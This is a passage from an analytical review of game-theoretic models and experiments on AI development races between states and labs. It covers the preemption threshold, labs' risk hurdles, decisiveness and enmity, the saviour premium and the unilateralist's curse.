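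These figures depend on some loose assumptions. The 15% risk comes from surveys of researchers about the dangers of AI in general, which did not ask how much of the danger comes from racing. If racing carried a 5% risk instead, the threshold for matching a pause at W = 1 would rise from 1.59 to 2.93, even though in this model a smaller risk also means a smaller gain in speed. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but one of the two states always wins in its formulas, so σ measures luck. Doubling σ lowers the threshold from 1.59 to about 0.76.

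States also give up very little by pausing in this model. If both stop, one of them still goes on to win safely, with the same probability as if both had raced, and neither loses anything from the delay. A government that expects to lose years of economic growth, or fears the pause will never end, would need a larger C to choose a pause than the formulas suggest.

The authors argue that C, as states perceive it, is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a pause in training the largest models, a poll in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a risk to humanity, and the government safety institutes founded since late 2023. This is decent evidence that the public and experts are worried, but weaker evidence of what the people who run national AI programmes believe. It also doesn't measure W, which may have risen too. An increase in W from 0.5 to 1 would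 cancel an increase in C from 0.29 to 1.59. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a separate essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, the authors accept that present investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they risk by racing.

### How the cost of catastrophe can cancel out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* concerns a later decision. Two states have systems they could deploy, and each must decide whether to go first. V is the value of AGI, I is the cost of deploying it, and π is the probability that it turns out to be safe. If it does, the follower gets a share S of the value and the leader gets the rest. If it doesn't, each state loses D. The payoffs are therefore

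leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, because the follower suffers just as much from the leader's mistake as the leader does. A state prefers leading to following if the first line is greater than the second. When we subtract one from the other, the catastrophe disappears, and what remains is the preemption threshold:

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

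The paper calls this the cancellation effect. A state that compared deployment with a world in which nobody deploys would need the leader's payoff to be above zero. That gives a second threshold, the survival threshold:

V > (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π).

Let S = 0, I = 10, π = 0.8 and D = 100. The preemption threshold is then 12.5 and the survival threshold is 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, a state expects to lose 14 if it deploys first and 20 if its rival does. Each therefore rushes to deploy, although both would get zero if neither did. The paper calls the range between the thresholds the "suicide region". If D doubles to 200, the preemption threshold stays at 12.5, so the states deploy at the same values of AGI as before. The survival threshold rises to 62.5, so deploying harms them over a wider range of those values.

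The region exists whenever the preemption threshold is the lower of the two, that is, when

I / (1 − 2S) < (I + (1 − π)D) / (1 − S).

Multiplying out and cancelling gives, for S below one half,

D > I × S / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π)).

The condition printed in the paper's proof still contains V, although neither threshold depends on it. If S = 0, any D above zero is enough to produce a suicide region. With I = 10 and π = 0.8, D has to exceed 16.7 when the follower keeps a fifth of the value, and 100 when it keeps two-fifths. A state that expects lock-in sets S near zero, so even a small shared danger produces a suicide region. This is also why the paper recommends sharing the prize.

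In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for companies. Above a critical market size, the firms in their model race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Any prisoner's dilemma produces this kind of mutual harm, so it does not depend on the particular payoffs in the preemption model. The claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference is a stronger one.

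The preemption paper supports that claim by comparing AGI with nuclear weapons. A state that holds back from a first nuclear strike normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and the threshold for striking becomes (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. This threshold rises with D, so deterrence works. But in this comparison the AGI state's rival is about to act, while the nuclear state's rival is not. Waiting is also unsafe with nuclear weapons in a crisis where each side expects the other to strike first.

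### What a state expects of its rival

The rival's next move matters more to the cancellation than anything peculiar to AGI does. Suppose that a state which waits expects its rival to deploy with probability ρ, and that both get zero if the rival holds off too. Keeping S = 0, the state should deploy if

V > (I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D) / π.

This equals the preemption threshold when ρ = 1, where D drops out, and the survival threshold when ρ = 0. With the numbers used above, the state deploys at 12.5 if it is certain that its rival will deploy, at 15 if it is 90% certain and at 25 if it thinks the odds are even. A larger D would raise the last two figures but not the first, so the size of the catastrophe is irrelevant only to a state that is certain its rival will deploy. If the state is nearly certain, D has to be very large to matter much.

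The preemption paper attributes its disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing: they describe the choice before a race begins, and it describes a race already under way. That is true, but the two models are closer than this explanation implies, because c also cancels out in the RAND model once the rival has accelerated. The main difference is that Abraham and colleagues leave open what the rival will do.

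In the moratorium model, one state's restraint lowers the expected harm even if its rival is certain to race, because the danger depends on who wins. Here is the size of the reduction in each model, using the examples above.

| | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | shared cost falls from 10 to 0 | shared cost stays at 10 |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (equal states) | risk falls from 12.3% to 0% | risk falls from 15% to 12.3% |
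| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | risk falls from 20% to 0% | risk stays at 20% |

Fear of catastrophe restrains a state only to the extent that the state's own choice changes the risk, so a small change in the assumptions can reverse a result. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country is enough to cause the full loss, and they note that the game would change if two were more dangerous than one. Suppose instead that each side loses 10 if one country accelerates and 20 if both do. With B = 60, a country that accelerates in response to the other gains 8 but loses a further 10, so it does better to hold back even if the other does not.

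Whether the winner's caution can protect everyone depends partly on whether the winner really takes all. The moratorium model ends when one state develops superintelligence, and its authors admit that a loser might carry on and build a dangerous system of its own. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent that. Without such an advantage, several systems would eventually come into use, the most careless developer would set much of the risk, and the RAND assumption would be nearer the truth. A consistent believer in lock-in has more reason to want to win than a sceptic does, but also more reason to think that its own precautions will count if it wins. The preemption model leaves out this second reason by giving both states' systems the same chance of being safe. (If each state thinks its own system is the safer one, D returns to the calculation, but as a reason to deploy first.)

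### Early, middle and late in a race

The RAND model fits best at an early stage, when governments are setting budgets and considering treaties and neither side can yet tell who will be first. The rival has not settled its policy, AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next year, and a threat to accelerate later can still influence the rival. Fear of a shared catastrophe can do much to restrain both sides at this stage, provided that they take the danger seriously and believe each other.

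Later in the race, each side can see roughly where the other stands and adjust its speed. The two-firm model of Fudenberg and Koh fits this stage. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm's capabilities get ahead of that research. Of the two firms, therefore, only the leader affects the risk. If the leader slows down, everyone becomes safer immediately, even if the other firm keeps racing until it catches up.

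The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens firms that have outrun safety research. In an example where safety research advances at half the firms' top speed, a hazard below 0.5 per unit of time is too low to sustain a joint slowdown. Between 0.5 and 1, racing and a joint slowdown are both equilibria, as in a trust dilemma. In one such case, a leader that slows down against a rival committed to racing earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader can gain by temporarily dropping back to the safe level even if its rival never slows. The added safety is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead that it gives up.

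This contradicts both the cancellation effect and the RAND result that racing is always the best response to racing, because in this model slowing down changes the leader's own danger. But the firms earn profits continuously and no one ever wins for good, so the model shows what fear of disaster can do in a race without lock-in. A leader that expected to lose everything permanently when its rival drew level would give up its lead much less readily.

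Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to pace frontier development, and that the heads of other American AI firms soon voiced support. One would expect such statements in a trust dilemma, but developers in a prisoner's dilemma might make them too, because they lose nothing by doing so.

The preemption model fits the last stage, when both systems are ready and a few more weeks of testing would only let the other side go first. The paper places the current race between the United States and China in the suicide region without estimating V, D or π. Its evidence is that both countries accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of extinction, but governments that did not believe the warnings would also have accelerated.

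The models make different predictions about a limited disaster that frightened everyone. According to the preemption paper, such a "warning shot" would not slow the race unless it led to new rules that changed the payoffs, because by itself it only raises D. In the RAND model with B = 20, a disaster that raised c from 10 to 20 would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma. The countries would still need to be at least 80% sure of each other's restraint before holding back, so one that was already racing might well continue. In the moratorium model with W = 1, a jump in C from 1 to 2 would likewise move two equal states from Preemption to Trust. A frightening accident could thus make an agreement possible if it happened in the early years, but might change nothing if it happened just before deployment.

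Monitoring also has different effects at different stages. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that choose when to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, fear of the shared disaster limits how far they push the technology. If they see it only after a delay, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first, and they go past that limit. Good monitoring therefore helps early in a race. In the preemption paper, too, a state that knows its rival cannot deploy for a year can wait until V reaches 37.5. But if monitoring reveals that a rival is about to deploy next week, the threshold falls back to 12.5, and the state may rush out a system it would otherwise have kept testing.

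## What makes the prize speed up a race more, or less?

In the three models of shared catastrophe, each state can only race or hold back. A lab can also choose how fast to go, and Gan uses that choice to separate two causes of speed. One is the contest for the prize, and the other is that each lab ignores the harm its haste does to the others.

### The contest and the neglected harm

In Gan's model, N labs each devote a constant share of their computing power to making their AI more capable. They start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that outdoes human scientists in every field. Safety research takes a fixed 5% of computing power, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. A slower lab therefore knows more about safety when it reaches the most dangerous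 systems. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's stake.

If there is no catastrophe, every lab ends up with a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize Π for commercial leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, so κ measures how decisive a head start is. When κ is zero, the winner is random, and when κ is very large, the first lab to arrive almost always wins. The size of the prize matters through its share of the whole industry's value, π = Π/(Π + NB), where N is the number of labs.

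Whether a lab accepts another month of delay depends on how much danger the month removes. Gan calls the smallest reduction that would persuade it the lab's hurdle. (The unit is cumulative hazard. A cut of 1% is roughly one percentage point off the chance of catastrophe, as long as that chance is small.) A racing lab's hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where r is the rate at which the lab discounts the future each month. Gan's main case has N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The first term is then 0.75% and the second 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month.

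To see where the terms come from, suppose one of the three labs waits a month while the others carry on. It loses 0.25% of the value of its stake because everything arrives later. Its chance of the prize also falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which lowers what it expects to end up with by another 2.5%. The delay makes all three labs safer, but this lab counts only its own third of that benefit. For the wait to be worthwhile to the lab, the month therefore has to remove three times 2.75%, or 8.25%, in risk. Multiplying by three turns the 0.25%, which is r, into Nr and the 2.5% into κ(N − 1)π.

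A common rule slows all the labs together, so no lab's odds of winning the prize change. Since the rule also reflects the benefit to everyone, the hurdle is just r.

| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Labs choose separately, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
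| Contest half as decisive | 4.5 | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three racing labs, main case | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest twice as decisive | 15.8 | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

The last step adds only six percentage points because the labs reach the 95% limit on the share of computing power they can put into capability. The other 5% is reserved for safety.

A larger prize has the same effect as a more decisive contest, since κ and π enter the hurdle only as a product. In the main case, a losing lab gets a quarter as much as the winner. If losers got half as much as the winner, π would be 0.25 and the chance of catastrophe 49%. If they got a tenth as much, π would be 0.75 and the chance 81%.

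These figures are the closest thing in Gan's model to an effect of belief in lock-in, but the connection is an inference, because Gan's prize is commercial leadership and nobody in the model wins permanent power. A lab that expected the winner to control the future permanently would presumably put the loser's stake near zero, which pushes π towards 1. It would probably also expect a small lead to decide the race, which raises κ. Starting from the main case, a larger prize can at most double the second term of the hurdle, whereas decisiveness has no upper limit.

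### How far to trust the split

The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability, and picks the value of κ that makes them do so. Discounting and neglected harm account for only 0.75 of the 8.3 points, and the contest accounts for the rest because κ was chosen to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong a contest would need to be to explain such a race, but it isn't evidence that the real contest is that strong.

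The share of the extra risk attributed to the contest also depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap to the common rule. If each lab instead first starts counting all the harm from its own research, the chance falls from 75% to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards closes only 39% of the original gap. The average of the two shares is 65%. Order matters because a lab that ignores two-thirds of the harm gives every private gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm.

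If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's average share drops to 44%. If that chance is below about 12%, labs would put more than half their computing power into capability even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, though for AI in general, not for a race at full speed. A lab whose managers think the danger is that small would race hard even without believing in lock-in. In this model, believing in lock-in would most change the behaviour of labs that take the danger seriously.

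### Decisiveness and luck

Even an enormous prize gives a lab little reason to cut corners if luck decides who wins it. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an early draft of the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, adds luck to Armstrong and colleagues' race between two teams. A team whose score is ahead by d wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−md)). The parameter m measures decisiveness and has the same mathematical form as Gan's κ. At m = 0, each team has an even chance of winning. As m grows without limit, the race approaches the original, in which the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead.

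The draft proves that risk rises with m when teams do not know their rival's capability, except where the risk is zero. When everyone's capability is public, the simulated risk also rises steeply at first, but it falls slightly once m passes about 20.

The earlier example of two teams that do not know their own capability shows how strong the effect is. Let D be the average gain in a team's chance of winning for each unit of safety it gives up. The same argument as before now gives

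s = 1/(2eD),

or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and no luck, D is 1 and the formula is the original one. Luck lowers D. The table gives the resulting risk of disaster.

| Chance that a lead of 0.1 wins | D | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 0.75 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% (m = 2) | 0.43 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 60% (m = 4) | 0.66 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 73% (m = 10) | 0.86 | 0% | 23% | 42% |
| 100% (no luck) | 1 | 0% | 33% | 50% |

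In the top row, two teams that regard losing as no better than disaster still take full precautions, because taking fewer would barely improve their chances of winning. Emery and colleagues likewise find in their simulations that enmity does more harm when decisiveness is high.

How decisive a real AI race would be depends on where progress comes from. The better-equipped developer will probably stay ahead if progress comes mainly from running known methods on more computing power, but if it depends on new algorithms, a weaker rival may find them first. People who believe in lock-in often expect AI to speed up AI research, so that small leads grow. The race they expect would then be at the bottom right of the table, where enmity and decisiveness are both high.

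### Leaders and laggards

When teams know each other's capabilities, near-ties are the most dangerous races in these one-shot models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that this can reverse when states can wait. In its model, each of two states decides in every period whether to deploy a technology or wait until it understands the technology better. Each state's knowledge advances at random, so a laggard may catch up. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of a strategic advantage, but also the highest chance of a disaster that harms both states. A state that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

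When enmity is moderate, or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits. In that case, the danger rises if the laggard catches up, because two equal states have more reason to hurry. When enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles on a system it does not understand. Catching up then reduces the danger, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble.

A simplified version shows where the line falls. Suppose the laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it wins with probability a, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise loses anyway. Put the payoffs at 0 for winning, −e for losing and −1 for disaster. Deploying is better when

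e > d/(a + d).

With a = 30% and d = 20%, the laggard gambles if its enmity is above 0.4. If it is so far behind that a is only 5%, its enmity must be above 0.8. A state that expects permanent rule by a hated rival could have enmity above 0.8, so belief in lock-in can keep laggards gambling when others would give up.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, one state starts ahead of the other. Both states hold back from deploying the most powerful available version if the risk of doing so is just above 20%. If the risk is just below 17%, both deploy it, whether they are ahead, behind or level. A safety advance that lowered the risk from the first level to the second would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. With higher enmity, safety advances begin to help sooner, because the states would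 have deployed the dangerous version anyway.

In Gan's model, labs undo only part of the benefit of more productive safety research. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But they raise the share of computing power they put into capability from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%.

### More competitors

In most of these models, the prize speeds up a race more when there are more competitors. This is true of the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources. Wioletta Dziuda, one of its three authors, explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) why firms might race even if they expect AGI to leave them worse off. By the same reasoning as in the cancellation effect, a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as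 well take part and hope to win.

In the model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk reverses at the critical market size above which AGI is a net loss for the firms. According to the Harris School, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, since a well-funded firm can pay for safety research alongside faster development.

In a different experiment, Gan has each new lab bring its own computing power. The hurdle rises from 5.0% a month with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% and then 81%. Gan assumes here that the industry's total hazard at any given speed stays the same however many labs there are. If each lab instead has its own fixed hazard, labs may slow down somewhat as others join, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates.

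Belief in lock-in could undo most of the benefit of having fewer labs. Going from three labs to two lowers the hurdle from 8.3% to 5.0% if a loser still keeps a business worth a quarter of the winner's takings. If the two remaining labs believed that the loser would keep nothing, π would be 1 and their hurdle would be 2 × 0.25% + 7.5%, or 8.0%, so they would race almost as hard as the original three.

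### Safety research that keeps moving

A pause is more attractive if safety research will soon catch up. In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, safety research advances at speed g, while firms can develop capabilities at any speed up to 1. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. If two level firms keep pace with safety research, their profits grow at g(α − β) and they run no risk. If they race, their profits grow at α − β, but a disaster may end everything. With a constant hazard λ, both prefer the slower pace when

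λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Faster safety research, with g = 0.8, would lower it to 0.2, because the firms would give up less growth by slowing to the pace of that research. Fiercer rivalry, with β = 1.8, would lower it to 0.1, because most of what each firm gained by racing would be the other's loss. So the two firms together stand to gain more from slowing down when the contest is closer to winner-take-all.

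That does not make a slowdown likely. A firm that moves ahead on its own still gains at the full rate α, however much the move hurts its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is easier to sustain when safety research is faster and when firms care more about future profits. But when the hazard rises in proportion to how far capabilities are ahead of safety, racing can remain an equilibrium, because each firm expects the other to race, even if safety research moves almost as fast as development can.

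Hidden progress further increases the temptation to break an agreement, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival can always resume development and try to catch up. But a firm that expected a short lead to become permanent would need to succeed in secret only once, so a slow reaction by its rival that would be harmless in an ordinary market might be enough to break the agreement.

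### How near the finish is

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) examines the length of the race. In its model, two teams need W rounds of work to reach AI supremacy. Each round brings a small benefit b, and the first team to finish wins a large prize B. A team that ignores safety works s times as fast, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has the highest payoff.

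When the finish is near, the prize outweighs everything the teams earn along the way. Two safe teams then share it after W rounds, for an average of B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe teams share it sooner but may lose it, for an average of s(1 − p)B/(2W). Both are better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/s.

But an unsafe team that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, and its average is s(1 − p)B/W. Suppose a team has no idea which kind of rival it will meet and treats both as equally likely. Safety then pays only if

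p > 1 − 1/(3s).

If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between those thresholds, all the teams would be better off if everyone were safe, but ignoring safety still spreads. Han and colleagues report that the results also hold when one team's setback hurts the other teams.

In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize. In simulations with a 60% risk of setback, unsafe teams take over in short races, but teams do better in long races if they are always safe, or if they start safe and then copy their rival.

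Neither threshold depends on the prize, B. Once the prize dominates the ordinary benefits, making it larger changes nothing, much as Gan's labs stop accelerating when they have no computing power left to divert. Before that point, the size of the prize affects which races count as short. With the paper's values of B = 10,000 and b = 4, the prize per round equals the ordinary benefits per round when the race lasts 2,500 rounds. A belief that multiplied B by 100 would raise that to 250,000 rounds, so someone who expects the winner to determine the future may treat a distant finish as if it were close.

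Gan also finds that labs race harder when time is short, but for a different reason. With decisiveness held at its main value, labs put 95% of their computing power into capability when a full-speed run would take 9 or 12 months, and 33% when it would take 36 months. Each month of exposure to a dangerous system carries more risk in a short, intense run, so finishing early removes some danger as well as adding some, which makes a month of delay worth less.

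### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tried a version of the Han model on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between a safe action, worth one step of progress, and an unsafe action, worth 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

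The player who had made more progress at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them. A winner could then lose everything. The probability of this was the fraction of rounds in which they had chosen the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser kept their points. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered the prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the unsafe share of choices was 56% in both groups. People's willingness to gamble in a separate task also did not predict how they played. A third group, added later with a maximum risk of 10%, chose unsafe 64% of the time, a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation from each of the others. The theory fits these results poorly because its evolutionary model predicts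 that safe play takes over at 90%, while real players barely responded to the extra risk.

The finding in the title comes from an exploratory analysis. When both players in a pair had just played safe, a player one step further behind had about 34% higher odds of choosing unsafe (p = 0.048). Leaving each player's first-round choice out of the regression reduces this to 27%, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.113). In a simpler regression that does not separate situations by the players' previous choices, players who were ahead chose unsafe slightly more often. The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is therefore weak, although it matches Stafford and colleagues' prediction for a capable laggard with high enmity.

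The rival's behaviour was a better predictor of unsafe play. In the same exploratory analysis, among players who had just played safe, the odds of choosing unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so (p = 0.002). In the preregistered regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the increase in odds was about a third and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han caution that neither association shows causation, because each choice depends on the whole history of the game.

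In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models, ran each model 60 times, and compared the results with those of 340 of the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54%. No model matched the variety of strategies that people used.

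Falling behind had no consistent effect on the models. In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, it did so 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. For GPT-5.4-nano the difference was small (84% and 87%). It is also unclear how well the models followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but could reconstruct the current state of the race only 37% of the time.

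Both studies fix the prize at 100 points. In an average game, two players who always act alike earn only about 9 to 18 points each from the rounds, so the race is always close to winner-take-all. The studies therefore cannot show whether a better payoff for second place would make anyone more careful. A reckless winner also loses only its own earnings, so neither study includes a shared catastrophe.

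Economists have varied the structure of prizes in simpler contests. Fernández Domingos and Han review these experiments and report that people often take greater risks when a contest is closer to winner-take-all, and also when they have little chance of winning. Risk-taking also varies with the rules, the players' gender and whether they have won or lost before. The winner-take-all finding supports the direction of the effect in the formal models, but these contests rarely involve a repeated race in which risky choices bring faster progress and the danger builds up. A direct test would change only how the AI race game divides its 100 points, giving the winner all of them in some pairs and 60 in others, with 40 for the loser.

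## Does caring about the long-run future make an actor readier to race?

The firms and players in these games want the prize for themselves. Many people who expect lock-in give a less selfish reason for wanting to win. They say the future could be very large and they want it to go well. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) calculate that the stars humanity could eventually reach might support roughly 10³⁵ human lives. One might expect anyone who takes that number seriously to do almost anything to win.

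### Scale and ratio

A huge number doesn't favour racing by itself, because it multiplies the value of a rival's future, and the loss from extinction, as well as the value of winning. Suppose an actor can secure victory by racing, with an 85% chance that its AI is safe. If it yields, a rival wins, with a 95% chance of safety. Let the actor's own safe future be worth N, the rival's safe future vN, and extinction 0. Racing is worth 0.85N and yielding is worth 0.95vN, so racing is better only if

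v < 0.85 / 0.95,

or about 0.89. N has dropped out. The actor should make the same choice whether N stands for a million lives or 10³⁵. What counts is how the rival's future compares with its own and with extinction. (Enmity is 1 − v here, so the actor races if its enmity is above about 0.11.)

Scale does matter when racing also affects things that don't grow with it, such as money or harm to people alive now. Suppose racing causes 5 units of present harm, and v is 0.5. Racing then improves the expected future by 0.375N. That gain is 3.75 if N is 10, which is less than the harm, but 375 if N is 1,000, which is far more. Someone who cares about the long-run future may therefore accept losses, including harm to other people, that others would refuse.

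The same reasoning can support giving up a race. At v = 0.95, yielding is better for the future by 0.0525N. A company that stood to earn 5 units by racing would race if N were 10, since racing would make the future only about half a unit worse, but it would yield if N were 1,000. A larger N strengthens the case for whichever choice the ratio already favours.

Caring about the long run can also change the ratio v, because a rival's victory may affect later generations differently from the present one. Suppose an actor expects the next fifty years under its rival to be 70% as good as under itself. If the rival's regime will eventually reform or fall, later centuries might be 95% as good. If the regime is locked in, they might be only 10% as good. An actor who cares mainly about people alive today uses v = 0.7 and races in both cases. An actor who cares almost entirely about later centuries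 yields in the first case and races in the second.

So in this example, concern for the long run restrains an actor that does not expect lock-in, but even a small expectation of lock-in reverses that effect. If the actor gives lock-in a probability q, v is 0.95 − 0.85q, which falls below 0.89 once q passes about 6.5%.

### The saviour premium

An actor may also want to win because it thinks its rivals are careless. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* adds this motive to its model of two states deciding whether to deploy AGI. In the basic model the cost of catastrophe, D, cancels out, because both states suffer it whoever deploys. Now let an actor believe that its own system would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability π_rival. If the winner takes everything, the advantage of going first is

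π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival),

where V is the value of AGI and I the cost of deploying it. The paper calls the last term the saviour premium. It is the expected loss from catastrophe that the actor thinks it prevents by getting there before its rival. The actor deploys when

V > (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self.

With I = 20, D = 100 and π_self = 0.8, an actor that thinks its rival is equally safe deploys once AGI is worth 25 to it. If it thinks the rival is only 70% safe, the threshold falls to 12.5. If D also doubles to 200, the threshold falls to zero, and the actor would deploy an AGI that was worth nothing to it to keep the rival from going first.

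The paper concludes that the actors most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry, but that holds only for actors who trust themselves more than their rivals. With invented values of I = 20 and D = 100, an actor that judged both its own system and its rival's 70% safe would deploy once V reached 28.6. If it judged the rival's system 80% safe, it would wait until V reached 42.9. An actor racing for the world's sake should be as willing to make way for a safer rival as to get ahead of a more dangerous one. This doesn't depend on the invented values, and outsiders can use it to test the actor's motive.

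Each side will often think its own system is the safer one. Suppose each gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and the other's 70%. At least one of them must be wrong, yet both are ready to deploy at a value of 12.5. Each then expects to lose 30 whether it leads or follows, although both would get zero if neither deployed. If both systems in fact have a 70% chance of being safe, the first to deploy has an expected loss of about 41.

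An actor that hurries can also lose the advantage that was meant to justify hurrying. The paper assumes that the probability of safety grows with research time τ as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of learning, but it treats that probability as fixed when calculating the saviour's threshold. Under this formula, an actor that would have reached an 80% probability of safety reaches only 70% if it cuts its safety research time by a quarter.

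### The unilateralist's curse

The preemption paper presents the saviour premium as a formal version of the "unilateralist's curse", a term from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). That paper considers several people who could each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. All of them want only the common good, and each judges the step independently, with some random error. If each acts on their own judgement, the step goes ahead if even one of them favours it, so the most optimistic person decides for everybody.

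Suppose the step would do one unit of harm, and people's errors in judging that harm follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. Each person then has a 16% chance of mistaking the step for a good one. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten. Nobody in the model is selfish, and their judgements aren't biased.

The two ideas are more different than the preemption paper implies. In the curse, the value of the step is the same whoever takes it, while the saviour premium exists only because the actor thinks it matters who goes first. But they can reinforce each other. If five labs' systems are all 70% safe, and each lab judges its own safety with a typical error of ten percentage points, the most confident lab will on average put itself at about 82%. If it judges the others correctly, it will also have the largest saviour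 premium and the lowest threshold for deploying. So when labs are about equally safe, the one that rushes ahead to protect the world will tend to be the one that most overrates its own safety.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg point out that a sufficiently rational person can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to anyone. That person would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think acting is a bad idea. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, works out an example with 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time. In that example, each person who thinks the step is good should take it only about 15% of the time.

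This correction is much weaker in a race. A lab can't treat its rivals' inaction as a judgement that deployment is dangerous, because their systems may not be ready. In the original model, a person who expects someone else to act also expects their own choice to make no difference to the result, whereas a lab that expects a careless rival to deploy next month takes that as its reason to deploy now.

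Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a "principle of conformity", under which each person acts alone rarely enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They could do this by holding a majority vote among everyone able to take the step and following the result. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on guidelines the following February. The principle offers little protection if one capable party refuses to follow it, and a would-be saviour fears that its rivals will refuse.

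One of their historical cases is closer to the saviour's reasoning than to the curse. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, but kept the idea to himself because he thought it threatened mankind. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he believed that Germany was probably working on a bomb. By their account, this started the British bomb project. Rotblat later left its American successor, the Manhattan Project, after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively.

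### Caution and competition

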